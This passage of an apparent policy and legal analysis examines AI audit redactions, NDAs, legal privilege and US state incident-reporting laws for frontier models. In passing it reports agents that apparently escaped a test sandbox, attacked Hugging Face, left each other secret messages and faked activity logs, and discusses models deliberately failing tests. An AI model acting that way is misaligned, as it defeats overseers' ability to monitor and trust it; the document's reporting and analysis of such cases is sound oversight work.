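Readers lost more from these redactions than from those in the Opus 4.6 report. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it, so another expert might reach a different number from the same evidence. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written in a personal capacity by one of the Hugging Face investigators and published in September, argued that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine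 human control, and that safety standards can't develop if people have to rely on opaque judgement. A financial auditor's opinion is useful without the underlying receipts partly because another auditor applying the same accounting rules would probably reach a similar one, but METR can't yet offer readers that assurance.

After reading a private version, METR also reviewed part of the risk report that Anthropic had published in August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

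*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) noted that the public version of the August report described AI as making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

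The public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate, so it was not false, but it left out how close that estimate was to two and how unsure the company was. Admitting that uncertainty probably would not have helped a competitor much. Unlike a blacked-out passage, a more confident sentence gives readers no sign that anything is missing. Readers found out because METR had read both versions.

### How to read a redaction summary statement

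An auditor might write, "The developer redacted nothing that was important to our conclusions." This unqualified statement means that someone who saw the redacted material thinks the public can follow the main argument without it. A qualified statement might be, "The developer redacted test results that were important to our conclusion about its safeguards." Readers then know that they can't fully check that conclusion, and roughly what they would need to do so. They may give it less weight, and a regulator with the power to demand documents would know what to ask for.

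The statements in METR's reports need more careful reading because those in the Frontier Risk Report and the Hugging Face report both make an exception for redactions noted elsewhere in the text. A reader has to find those notes before concluding that nothing important is missing. In the Hugging Face report, the statement covered only important redactions that METR and OpenAI could not agree on how to describe. OpenAI cut most of the raw reasoning excerpts, but METR did not have to qualify the statement because the report explained the cut.

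A fact may also matter to someone else without affecting the auditor's conclusions. The Hugging Face investigators left out some search terms because they named outside services that nobody had publicly connected with the incident. The names didn't affect conclusions about how the agents had behaved. The companies behind those services would surely want to know about the searches, though OpenAI may have told them privately.

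A redaction summary statement also doesn't cover evidence that the auditor never saw or chose to leave out. In the Hugging Face investigation, the limits on dates and questions probably kept more from the public than the redactions did. METR disclosed those limits separately, so anyone who read only the statement at the top would have missed them.

### How the terms changed

After the Frontier Risk Report, METR said that future assessments needed clearer standards for what developers should disclose to the assessor and the public. It made some progress in October, when it published an approach to transparency that both of its November reports on Anthropic cite. Under this approach, METR could report that Anthropic had made redactions even if they didn't affect METR's findings. In the spring, it had mentioned only redactions it considered highly relevant.

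METR had gained a clearer right to tell readers about redactions, but it could not prevent them. Anthropic could still remove any non-public information, and it seems to have removed much more of the important evidence than the four companies did in the spring. This may be partly because the pace of a company's research is more commercially sensitive than most facts about how its agents misbehave.

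METR's latest proposal, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, describes the evidence that developers should produce and publish. METR wants to analyse developers' internal incidents, including whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment. It also wants to study whether a developer's internal agents could get away with causing serious harm, and how much AI is accelerating the developer's progress. The analysis of training would go well beyond the August investigation.

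METR can't make any developer accept the proposal. Anthropic says it has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, but the pledge does not settle what those evaluators may publish. Anthropic also says evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. METR refuses payment, which removes most of the financial dependence, but it still depends on developers for access.

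### The invented case

Suppose the developer in the invented case offered the auditor the terms that METR had at Anthropic in the autumn. The auditor could publish its main conclusions about the model's capability and safeguards, but the developer could remove the test results and any account of how the safeguards work. The auditor could tell readers about these removals and say that its conclusion about the safeguards depended on the missing material. That would be enough to alert a regulator before the release, and it would give an attacker little practical help. But the auditor's actual NDA contains no such right and makes even a statement summarizing the redactions confidential. The auditor would have to persuade the developer to change the contract. If the new terms also required the auditor to share the text a week before publication, only one of the two weeks would remain for negotiating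 and writing.

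## Can a developer keep an audit report secret through legal privilege?

A developer can't use an NDA with its auditor to refuse a court order to give an audit report to someone who is suing it. Legal privilege offers stronger protection because it lets a party withhold certain communications or documents in legal proceedings, and a company can usually assert it against regulators as well as private opponents. The privilege belongs to the client, so an auditor working for a developer's lawyers can't give it up on the developer's behalf.

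In the United States, a developer's claim of privilege over a routine audit of a new model would probably fail. The developer would have a better chance if its lawyers commissioned the audit to answer a specific legal question, or if it expected a lawsuit.

### What US law protects

Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. It doesn't cover business advice from a lawyer, but many documents serve both purposes. For those documents, most federal courts ask whether legal advice was the primary purpose. In *In re Kellogg Brown & Root* (2014), the federal appeals court in Washington, DC applied a broader test and treated an internal investigation as privileged because legal advice was one of its significant purposes. The Supreme Court agreed to hear a case about this disagreement but dismissed it in January 2023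 without deciding the question. California's state courts look at the dominant purpose of the whole relationship between lawyer and client, which tends to favour the company.

The leading case on corporate privilege is *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). Lawyers for Upjohn, a drug manufacturer, had sent managers a questionnaire about possible bribes to foreign officials, and the tax authorities wanted the answers. The Supreme Court held that the answers were privileged, even those from employees too junior to act on the lawyers' advice. It added that the privilege protects communications and not the underlying facts. A manager who could refuse to reveal what he had told the lawyers about a payment would still have to say, if asked, whether he had made it.

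The same distinction would apply to a dangerous-capability finding. If a safety researcher emails the company's lawyers to ask about a test, the email may be privileged, but the fact that the model explained how to make a toxin is not. A log of the test made before anyone consulted a lawyer doesn't become privileged when someone attaches it to an email.

In *United States v. Kovel* (1961), a federal appeals court extended attorney-client privilege to an accountant who worked for a tax law firm, comparing him to an interpreter who helps a lawyer understand a client speaking a foreign language. The privilege applies only when the client is seeking the lawyer's legal advice. If the client wants the accountant's own advice, there is no privilege, even if a lawyer hired the accountant. The privilege could therefore cover a biologist's explanation of test results to a developer's lawyers, but probably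 not a biologist's advice to the developer's engineers on how to fix a safeguard.

Work-product protection covers documents that a party, its lawyers or its consultants prepare because they expect litigation. Many federal courts deny it to documents that would have been created in substantially similar form without the prospect of a lawsuit. Unlike attorney-client privilege, it can cover documents that are not communications with a lawyer. But it is also weaker, because an opponent can obtain factual material by showing that it has a substantial need for the material and cannot reasonably get the equivalent elsewhere. Federal rules also make it hard to question an expert whom the other side hired for litigation but will not call as a witness. An opponent may therefore have to get the facts from the developer's own staff and records.

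### Reports on data breaches

The closest precedents for audit reports come from lawsuits over stolen data. After a breach, a company typically hires a law firm, which brings in security specialists to find out what happened. Customers sue and ask for the specialists' report. The company says the report was for its lawyers, and the customers reply that any company would have wanted one anyway. McGuireWoods (2021), a law firm that follows these cases, noted that only a handful of companies had succeeded in claiming work-product protection.

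The bank Capital One had taken more precautions than most. It had hired Mandiant, a security company, to respond to any incident. After discovering a breach in July 2019, it retained the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, and the three signed a new agreement that put Mandiant under Debevoise's direction. Mandiant sent its report to Debevoise first. But the new agreement covered the same services as the old one, and Capital One first paid for them from a retainer it had classed as a "business critical" expense. According to the law firm Willkie (2020), the report also went to about fifty employees, four federal regulators and an accounting firm.

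The US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia ordered Capital One to give its customers Mandiant's report (*In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation*). For the report to be protected, litigation had to be a real likelihood when Mandiant wrote it, which nobody disputed. Capital One also had to show that Mandiant would not have written essentially the same report without the prospect of litigation, and it could not.

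Clark Hill, a law firm, lost a similar argument in January 2021. Guo Wengui, a Chinese businessman and former client, sued it after hackers published his confidential information. Clark Hill's outside lawyers had hired the consultants, Duff & Phelps, and the firm had no earlier contract with them. But it had shared their report with its own IT staff and the FBI, and the report included recommendations for improving security. Bloomberg Law's *Clark Hill Must Give Forensics to Client After Cyberattack* (2021) reported that the judge decided the firm would have had a substantially similar report made in any case. Clark Hill had also refused to answer written questions about why the attack happened, on the grounds that everything it understood about the cause came from its lawyers and their consultants. The judge rejected that claim too, which would have let a company hide almost any fact by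 having its lawyers find out first.

The contract weakened the privilege claim of Rutter's, a chain of convenience stores. The company learned of a possible data breach in May 2019, and its lawyers hired the investigators Kroll the next day. Hunton's *Another Court Deems Forensic Investigation Report Neither Privileged Nor Work Product Protected* quotes Kroll's statement of work, which gave the overall purpose as determining whether anyone had compromised sensitive data. The judge reasoned in 2021 that a company that doesn't yet know whether it has suffered a breach can't be preparing for a lawsuit about one. Kroll had also worked alongside the company's IT staff and given its report directly to the company.

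Target and Experian used privilege to keep investigation reports on their data breaches secret. After Target's 2013 breach, payment-card industry rules required an investigation whose results Target had to share. Target accepted that customers could see that investigation, but its lawyers supervised a separate one to help them advise the company. In 2015 a judge examined the disputed documents privately and upheld most of Target's privilege claims. In the Experian case, decided in 2017, outside lawyers hired Mandiant after the breach and received the full report, while the company's incident-response team got only a redacted version. Mandiant had worked for Experian before, but the judge treated that earlier work as a separate job.

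These decisions are not entirely consistent. Capital One and Experian both used Mandiant before and after their breaches, and in both cases the lawyers received the report first. The main difference is that Experian could show that its lawyers used the report and its technicians didn't have all of it, whereas Capital One used its report throughout the business. Target had a second investigation that clearly met its business needs. Having a lawyer sign the contract helped only when the lawyer's involvement changed what the investigators did or who saw the results.

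### Three ways of testing a model

These rulings don't bind a judge deciding a case about AI, but they suggest how one might reason. A routine pre-release audit is the easiest to classify. Developers test each major model to decide whether to release it and with what safeguards, and they would do so even if no one was likely to sue. After a breach in 2015, the health insurer Premera Blue Cross tried to withhold security audits from 2013 and 2014. A judge called the audits normal business functions and ordered Premera to hand them over, although it had put its lawyers in charge of them.

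A legal requirement to test probably wouldn't make the resulting report privileged. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, argue that technical work doesn't become legal advice because the law demands it. They acknowledge some tension with a commentary by the legal research group The Sedona Conference (2019), which suggests that legally mandated audits may be privileged.

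In a red-team exercise, testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave or to get past its safeguards. A developer could claim privilege over the results if its outside lawyers commissioned the exercise to advise on whether the safeguards meet a particular statute. The restaurant chain Arby's succeeded with a similar claim in 2019 because it had hired a technical consultant solely to help its lawyer assess whether the company complied with the payment-card industry's security standard. The developer's claim would be weaker if its engineers also used the results to repair the model, and weaker still if executives used them to choose a release date.

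A developer could follow Target and run two exercises, one for the engineers and one for the lawyers. That would be expensive, with little reason to do it if the engineers' version contains the same damaging results. The developer also can't make the model's behaviour privileged. Another tester with access to the same version could enter similar prompts and record the answers.

After an incident, a developer can more easily show that it expected litigation, but it still has to show that its investigation would have been different without that prospect. A company whose agents have broken into another company's servers needs to know how they did it anyway, if only to stop them from doing it again. To be privileged, the investigation would have to focus on a legal problem. The hotel company Marriott successfully claimed privilege in 2021 because its lawyers had hired IBM to help them respond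 to regulators and prepare for litigation, which the judge called a "precise, limited problem".

Even then, the agents' transcripts would not be privileged, because the agents produced them during the test and not for a lawyer. They are like the server logs in a breach case, which customers can usually obtain. A developer could ask the court to keep the transcripts from competitors and the public as trade secrets, but the other side's lawyers would normally still see them.

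Work-product claims may also be easier to defeat when the tested model is no longer available. In the Experian case, the customers could examine copies of the same servers that Mandiant had studied, so they had less need for its report. After the Hugging Face incident, even OpenAI's own researchers could no longer use the main model involved. If a developer has retired a model, an existing test report may be the only good evidence of what the model could do, and an opponent could argue that they therefore have a substantial need for it.

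### What happens when the developer shares the report

A company can waive, or lose, privilege by disclosing a privileged document. Attorney-client privilege is easier to lose than work-product protection, because giving a privileged report to almost any outsider can waive it. Work-product protection usually survives unless the company gives the document to an adversary or makes it much easier for an adversary to get. In *United States v. Deloitte* (2010), Dow Chemical had shown its lawyers' analysis of a tax dispute to its financial auditor, Deloitte. The appeals court held that Dow had not waived work-product protection, because Deloitte was not its opponent and was obliged to keep the analysis confidential.

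If a developer lets an auditor under an NDA read a lawyer's memo about a model, it could lose attorney-client privilege over the memo but may keep work-product protection. Developers' lawyers therefore have a reason to withhold documents that contain legal advice from auditors, even when those documents discuss safety.

Regulators are harder to classify because a regulator that helps a company may later sue it. A developer might want to show a privileged report to a regulator but withhold it from private plaintiffs. This would require selective waiver, which one federal appeals court accepted in *Diversified Industries v. Meredith* (1978). Most other federal appeals courts that have considered selective waiver have rejected it.

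*In re Columbia/HCA Healthcare Corporation Billing Practices Litigation* (2002) shows how a company can lose privilege over an audit by sharing it with the government. During a fraud investigation, the hospital company gave internal audits of its patient billing to the Justice Department, which agreed to keep them confidential. Private insurers and patients then sued over the same billing, and the appeals court ordered the company to hand over the audits. The majority reasoned that the privilege exists to encourage clients to speak frankly to their lawyers, not to help the government investigate. It also thought a company should not be able to choose which of its opponents see a document. The dissenting judge objected that companies would stop volunteering such material, leaving the government worse informed and private plaintiffs no better off.

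In some areas, Congress has let companies report to the government without waiving privilege. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, for example, says that companies don't waive privilege by making the reports it requires. Without a similar rule, a developer that voluntarily gives a regulator the findings of a lawyer-led investigation of its model should expect private plaintiffs to ask for them too.

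Publishing a report ends any privilege in the published text, but not necessarily in the unpublished material behind it. In *In re von Bulow* (1987), a lawyer had published a book about his client's case, and the appeals court held that this waived privilege only for the conversations the book revealed. But a company that relies on part of an investigation to defend itself in court may have to disclose the rest, because it would be unfair to show only the helpful part.

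### Is there a privilege for auditors?

Auditors have no general privilege of their own. In *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1984), the tax authorities wanted an accounting firm's working papers on the tax liabilities of Amerada Hess, an oil company it audited. An appeals court had created a protection for such papers, modelled on the one for lawyers' work product, but the Supreme Court unanimously rejected it. The Court said that a lawyer is a client's confidential adviser and advocate, whereas an independent auditor who certifies a company's public accounts has a "public watchdog" function and owes loyalty to the investors who rely on those accounts.

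Arthur Young had warned that companies would tell auditors less if the government could read their papers. The Court thought companies had a good reason to be candid anyway, because an auditor who suspects that a client is hiding something can refuse to give it a clean opinion. That incentive would be weaker for AI developers. Few buyers of a model would notice that METR had declined to assess it, and for most evaluations no law requires the developer to obtain an opinion. But the Court's main argument still applies. The more an AI auditor presents itself as independent and invites the public to rely on its conclusions, the less its papers resemble those of a lawyer's assistant. The ruling in *Arthur Young* doesn't make an auditor's papers public, since the government still needs a legal power to demand them.

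Some companies have also claimed a privilege for self-critical analysis, arguing that they will examine their own failings honestly only if nobody can use the results against them. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a federal court in Washington, D.C. accepted a version of this argument for hospital staff reviewing patients' deaths. Courts have since mostly rejected or narrowed the privilege, although statutes protect some medical and environmental reviews.

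*Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992) is the most relevant decision for model testing. An injured seaman wanted the minutes of his ship's safety committee. The federal appeals court for the western states refused to protect routine safety reviews done before an accident, because companies already have strong reasons to conduct them, including avoiding lawsuits. A California state court also declined to recognise the privilege in *Cloud v. Superior Court* (1996), because only the state legislature can create new privileges.

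### England and the European Union

English law has separate privileges for legal advice and for litigation. Legal advice privilege does not generally cover a client's or lawyer's communications with outside experts, so a developer would need litigation privilege to protect a technical audit. Litigation privilege applies only if a lawsuit or prosecution is under way or reasonably in prospect, and litigation must be the dominant purpose of the document.

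In *Serious Fraud Office v Eurasian Natural Resources Corporation* (2018), the Court of Appeal applied this generously. A mining company had investigated allegations of corruption before prosecutors opened a formal investigation, and the court protected the interview notes of the company's lawyers and most of the forensic accountants' work. It accepted that investigating to avoid or settle a prosecution can count as preparing for one. This would help a developer protect an investigation after a serious incident, but not an ordinary test before release.

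EU law gives in-house lawyers less protection. In *Akzo Nobel Chemicals v Commission* (2010), the EU's highest court held that a company could not withhold emails with its in-house lawyer from a European Commission competition investigation. It reasoned that an employee can't be as independent of the company as an outside lawyer. The case concerned competition law, but the Commission also enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models and could argue that the same limit applies there. If that argument succeeded, a developer whose own legal department commissioned an audit could not claim privilege under EU law, even if it had a plausible claim in the United States.

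### How privilege changes what investigators write

Between 2020 and 2022, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods conducted 69 interviews about responses to data breaches with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One lawyer estimated that about 75% of his cases produced a written report before the Capital One decision, and at most 25% did afterwards. An investigator said lawyers requested a formal report less than 5% of the time, because it would have to record "all the screw ups".

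When investigators did write a report, lawyers helped draft it. One lawyer told them to use no adjectives or adverbs. A former investigator recalled arguing for two or three days with lawyers who did not want him to say that a particular server was vulnerable. Lawyers were especially wary of written recommendations, because a client that ignored one and then suffered another breach would look negligent. Some lawyers hoped to strengthen a privilege claim by hiring investigators who had never worked with the client, but those investigators then had to learn the client's systems during an emergency.

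These precautions made it harder for companies to learn from breaches. Technical staff sometimes heard recommendations second-hand from lawyers who had misunderstood them, and had no document to show when asking for money to fix the problem. Insurers almost never received written reports. A regulator told Schwarcz and colleagues that he had more or less stopped asking for reports because there usually were none. A state insurance regulator had more success with the insurers it supervised, because it could threaten to revoke their licences.

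The interviews can't show how common each practice is across the industry, and the researchers worked from notes, not recordings. But investigators and lawyers described much the same habits, and the lawyers had little reason to exaggerate how much they kept out of writing.

The researchers found less evidence that worries about disclosure discouraged security testing before a breach. Lawyers did soften some of the test reports, and one asked a security company to leave an alarming assessment as a draft, but most interviewees thought the benefits of testing far outweighed the legal risk. Pre-release audits of AI models resemble this testing more than they resemble breach investigations. A developer's lawyers might therefore try to influence an audit's wording, but the study gives little reason to expect them to stop the audit. They could be much more restrictive after an incident.

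Schwarcz and colleagues propose protecting all breach investigations, whether or not a lawyer runs them, and letting companies share the results without waiving the protection. In return, companies would have to disclose specified forensic evidence. For AI, that could mean protecting an investigator's candid analysis while requiring the developer to hand over the transcripts. The proposal would remove the reason to avoid writing things down, but only if the law defined the required evidence well enough that a developer couldn't leave out the important parts.

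### The attorneys general and OpenAI

US states have begun demanding the kind of material that companies usually claim is privileged. In June 2026 a coalition of attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, sent OpenAI a subpoena. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) puts their number at 42. *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal as reporting that they wanted documents on advertising, health data, children and model sycophancy (the tendency to flatter users), among other subjects.

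The Hugging Face incident led to demands closer to auditors' work. In a letter of August 3, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen colleagues asked OpenAI to preserve all materials on the intrusion, including any internal review or investigation. The letter also covered records of OpenAI's procedures for testing models safely and of any concerns or recommendations about additional safeguards. Three weeks later, the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena for all potentially relevant documents, data and information, to determine whether OpenAI had broken the state's consumer protection laws.

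The August letter asked OpenAI only to preserve documents, and it didn't mention privilege. A company that receives such a letter should preserve its privileged documents too. If it later has to produce documents, it can withhold the privileged ones, normally by listing them so that the other side can challenge each claim. OpenAI would have its strongest claim to privilege over its lawyers' own analysis of the company's liability. Its claim would be weak for warnings about safeguards that engineers wrote before the incident, since engineers write such warnings to get a problem fixed.

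OpenAI made some of the facts public when it released a technical report on the incident in the same week as Alabama's subpoena. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* described how a monitoring tool had alerted the company to suspicious activity on June 27, and how on-call staff decided not to stop the test. OpenAI can't now claim privilege over the alert itself. It might still protect what its lawyers said about the alert, provided they were giving legal advice that OpenAI has not disclosed.

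### The invented case

The developer in the invented case hired the auditor to test a model before release, as it presumably does with its other models, and not to help its lawyers. The auditor's report, the test results and the emails in which the safety staff disputed the finding about safeguards are therefore probably not privileged. A regulator with subpoena power could probably get them despite the NDA, if it knew to ask. The developer may now ask its lawyers whether its safeguards are "adequate" under its published framework, and their advice would be privileged. It may also ask the auditor to sign a new contract with its law firm and report only to the lawyers. That would not make the existing report privileged, but it could help the developer withhold later ones. The auditor should therefore ask, before signing, what legal question the new work is meant to answer.

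## What must developers report to governments?

Neither an NDA nor legal privilege excuses a developer from a statute that requires it to report facts to a government. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed such statutes for frontier models. The US statutes mainly require developers to report incidents, so a developer usually doesn't have to tell a US agency when its auditor finds a dangerous capability. It may have to publish a summary when it releases the model, and the EU's regulator should receive much more detail.

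### The three state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on January 1, 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul first signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, but it later changed substantially. The final version comes from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which she signed on March 27, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed on July 6 with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027, so only California's duties are in force in December 2026.

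Legislators in the three states used nearly the same definitions. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. It counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but only large ones must publish safety frameworks, summarise their risk assessments and tell the state about risks from internal use. The penalties also apply only to large developers, so none of the three laws sets a fine for a smaller developer that fails to report an incident.

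| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; safety framework and annual audit from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after determining that one occurred, or after learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one did | 72 hours after learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one occurred |
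| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the office accepts | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer gives the state in writing |

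All three laws have a shorter deadline for emergencies. If a developer learns that a critical safety incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This rule applies only when the danger arises from a critical safety incident.

Hochul had wanted New York to copy California's 15 days and to require reports only of incidents that had definitely happened. Legislators held out for 72 hours and for reports based on reasonable belief, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). An auditor's message may give the developer that reasonable belief, and the 72 hours would then run from the message. In California, a developer that disputes its auditor's account could argue that it hasn't yet discovered an incident. An auditor who sees signs of an incident should therefore send the developer the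 facts in writing.

The states' incident reporting forms need to cover only the date, why the event qualifies as an incident, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) lists details that a report could leave out, including how hard it was for the model to escape its test environment, how long the developer took to notice and whether similar incidents had happened before.

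These incident-reporting duties do not apply to auditors. Members of the public may also report critical safety incidents, and an auditor could presumably use that channel. But the agencies must review developers' reports and may ignore the public's, and the reporting provisions do not release an auditor from an NDA.

### Is a dangerous capability an incident?

The three states define a critical safety incident identically, as any one of four events:

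- Someone accesses, alters or copies a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it work) without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, under conditions that show a greater risk of catastrophe.

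If an auditor finds that a model could give a novice expert-level help in making a biological weapon, the finding may well describe a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has yet used the model that way. The statutes define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do at least one of the following: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft; or evade the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form, so the developer could object that people can already find the same information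 elsewhere.

Even if the finding does describe a catastrophic risk, the developer doesn't have to report it as an incident until the risk has materialised and caused harm. The provisions on model weights and loss of control also require a report only if someone has been injured or killed, so the theft of a model's weights would not trigger them by itself, however dangerous the model.

It is also unclear how much harm triggers the duty to report. If a terrorist followed a model's advice and killed three people, the developer could argue that the risk of more than 50 casualties had not materialised. A regulator could answer that the legislature had this kind of attack in mind and that any resulting harm counts. Arnold and Llerena seem to read the provision as requiring harm on the larger scale.

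The California Legislature apparently hoped for earlier warnings. It wrote in its findings that incident reports would help the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. It also told courts to interpret the act liberally. But a judge could not easily read "harm" to include a test result, especially because the act deals with risk assessments separately.

OpenAI has since announced a finding of this kind. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI said its upcoming model Astra had reached a critical safety threshold because it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks autonomously. OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls. Because the finding involved no harm or deception, it was not a critical safety incident, and OpenAI didn't have to report it as one.

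### When a model deceives its developer

The deception provision is the only one that doesn't require harm. It applies when a model deceives its developer outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Reporting deception before anyone is hurt makes sense because a model that hides what it is doing can defeat the tests and monitoring its developer relies on to find other dangers.

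The biological finding still doesn't qualify, because a model that answers questions about pathogens isn't deceiving anybody. A finding that the model had deliberately failed the biology test to seem less capable might qualify, because the auditor would have designed that test to measure knowledge, not to provoke deception. If Apollo Research found the same behaviour in a test designed to provoke it, the developer would not have to report the result, so auditors who specialise in deception are the least likely to produce reportable evidence of it.

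The Hugging Face attack is the best-known case so far. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, which fits the law's wording better. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking ability, not to elicit an unexpected attack on a real company. But Arnold and Llerena were unsure whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, since nobody had yet said publicly whether the agents tried to hide their actions. They also doubted that an attack with no injuries and limited financial damage demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

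On August 10, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Later that month, OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports, which described agents leaving each other secret messages and faking parts of their activity logs. The reports make it easier to argue that the agents deceived their developer, but they don't settle whether the agents demonstrated a greater risk of catastrophe. The office has not publicly changed its view. A spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

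That is a fair point, since a state office could do little with thousands of reports of minor intrusions. But Arnold and Llerena have a strong objection to the deception provision. A developer often can't tell whether a model was being deceptive, or whether the risk has increased, without an investigation. Governments want incident reports partly to find out such things, yet the developer must already know the answers to decide whether to report.

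The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, was broader. It would have required developers to report events such as the unauthorised use of a model, or a critical failure of its technical controls, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That rule would have been easier to apply to the Hugging Face attack, and perhaps to Anthropic's failure to run its biological filters on contractors' chats. It would still have required an incident, so a finding about a model's capability alone would probably not have qualified.

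### Risks from internal use

An auditor's finding could reach a state agency before a model's release if it concerns the developer's own use of the model. Large developers must send the state a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of their frontier models. This duty applies even if no harm has occurred, and it isn't expressly limited to assessments the developer carried out itself. If METR concluded that a company's internal agents could plausibly escape its control and cause a catastrophe, the company would probably have to include this in its next summary.

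This duty probably doesn't cover the biological finding, because the danger comes mainly from customers who will use the model after its release. It might cover the finding if many people already had access. The laws don't define internal use, but they say that giving a model to outsiders mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count as deploying it. A state could therefore argue that a model that thousands of contractors can use is still in internal use.

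The summaries are also infrequent. A developer could file one, receive a finding the next day and release the model a month later, before the next summary is due.

### What a developer must publish at release

All three states require a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Giving the model to an auditor for testing doesn't count as deployment, so an audit alone doesn't trigger a report, and a developer that never releases the model doesn't have to publish one.

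A large developer's report must summarise the catastrophic risk assessments that the developer conducted under its safety framework, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The report must therefore include a dangerous-capability finding if one of those assessments produced it. If the auditor tested the model under a separate research agreement, the developer could argue that the test was not part of its framework and leave the finding out. That argument would be weak if the framework named outside testing as a step in deciding whether to release a model, and SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks.

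A summary can be brief, and none of the three laws requires the developer to name the auditor, quote its report or mention that the two disagreed about safeguards. The developer may also redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Prompts and harmful answers would clearly qualify for redaction, but the developer would find it harder to justify removing the conclusion that the model reached a threshold in its own framework.

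Illinois will require developers to publish basic transparency reports from January 2027. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* notes that the state doesn't require a safety framework until 2028, so the summaries of assessments made under a framework may mean little in the first year.

### What a developer may not say

The three laws also prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they comply with their own frameworks. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.

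An auditor's finding can change what the developer may say, even if an NDA keeps the finding secret. Before the audit, a company might honestly and reasonably write that it knows of no way its model could help a novice make a biological weapon. It could not write that in good faith once its safety staff had accepted an auditor's finding to the contrary. If the state's attorney general sued over the statement, the audit report would be good evidence of what the company knew, and it probably would not be privileged.

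Outside the documents it must publish, the developer can stay silent on the subject without breaking the ban. But a statement can mislead by omission even if every word is true. If a company announces that "independent biologists tested the model extensively before release" and leaves out that they found it dangerous, readers would reasonably take the announcement as reassurance.

Disagreements about safeguards are harder to judge. A developer that calls its safeguards adequate is giving an opinion, and an auditor's disagreement doesn't make that opinion false. The developer could defend itself by showing that it had considered the auditor's evidence and had reasons for rejecting it. Its defence would be much weaker if it had never tried to reproduce the auditor's result.

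Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. IRMI, an insurance-industry publisher, notes that New York's law gives private parties no right to sue over a violation, and the same is true in Illinois. In all three states, a developer that breaks its own framework can also face a penalty, but it has no general duty to report the breach.

### The European Union

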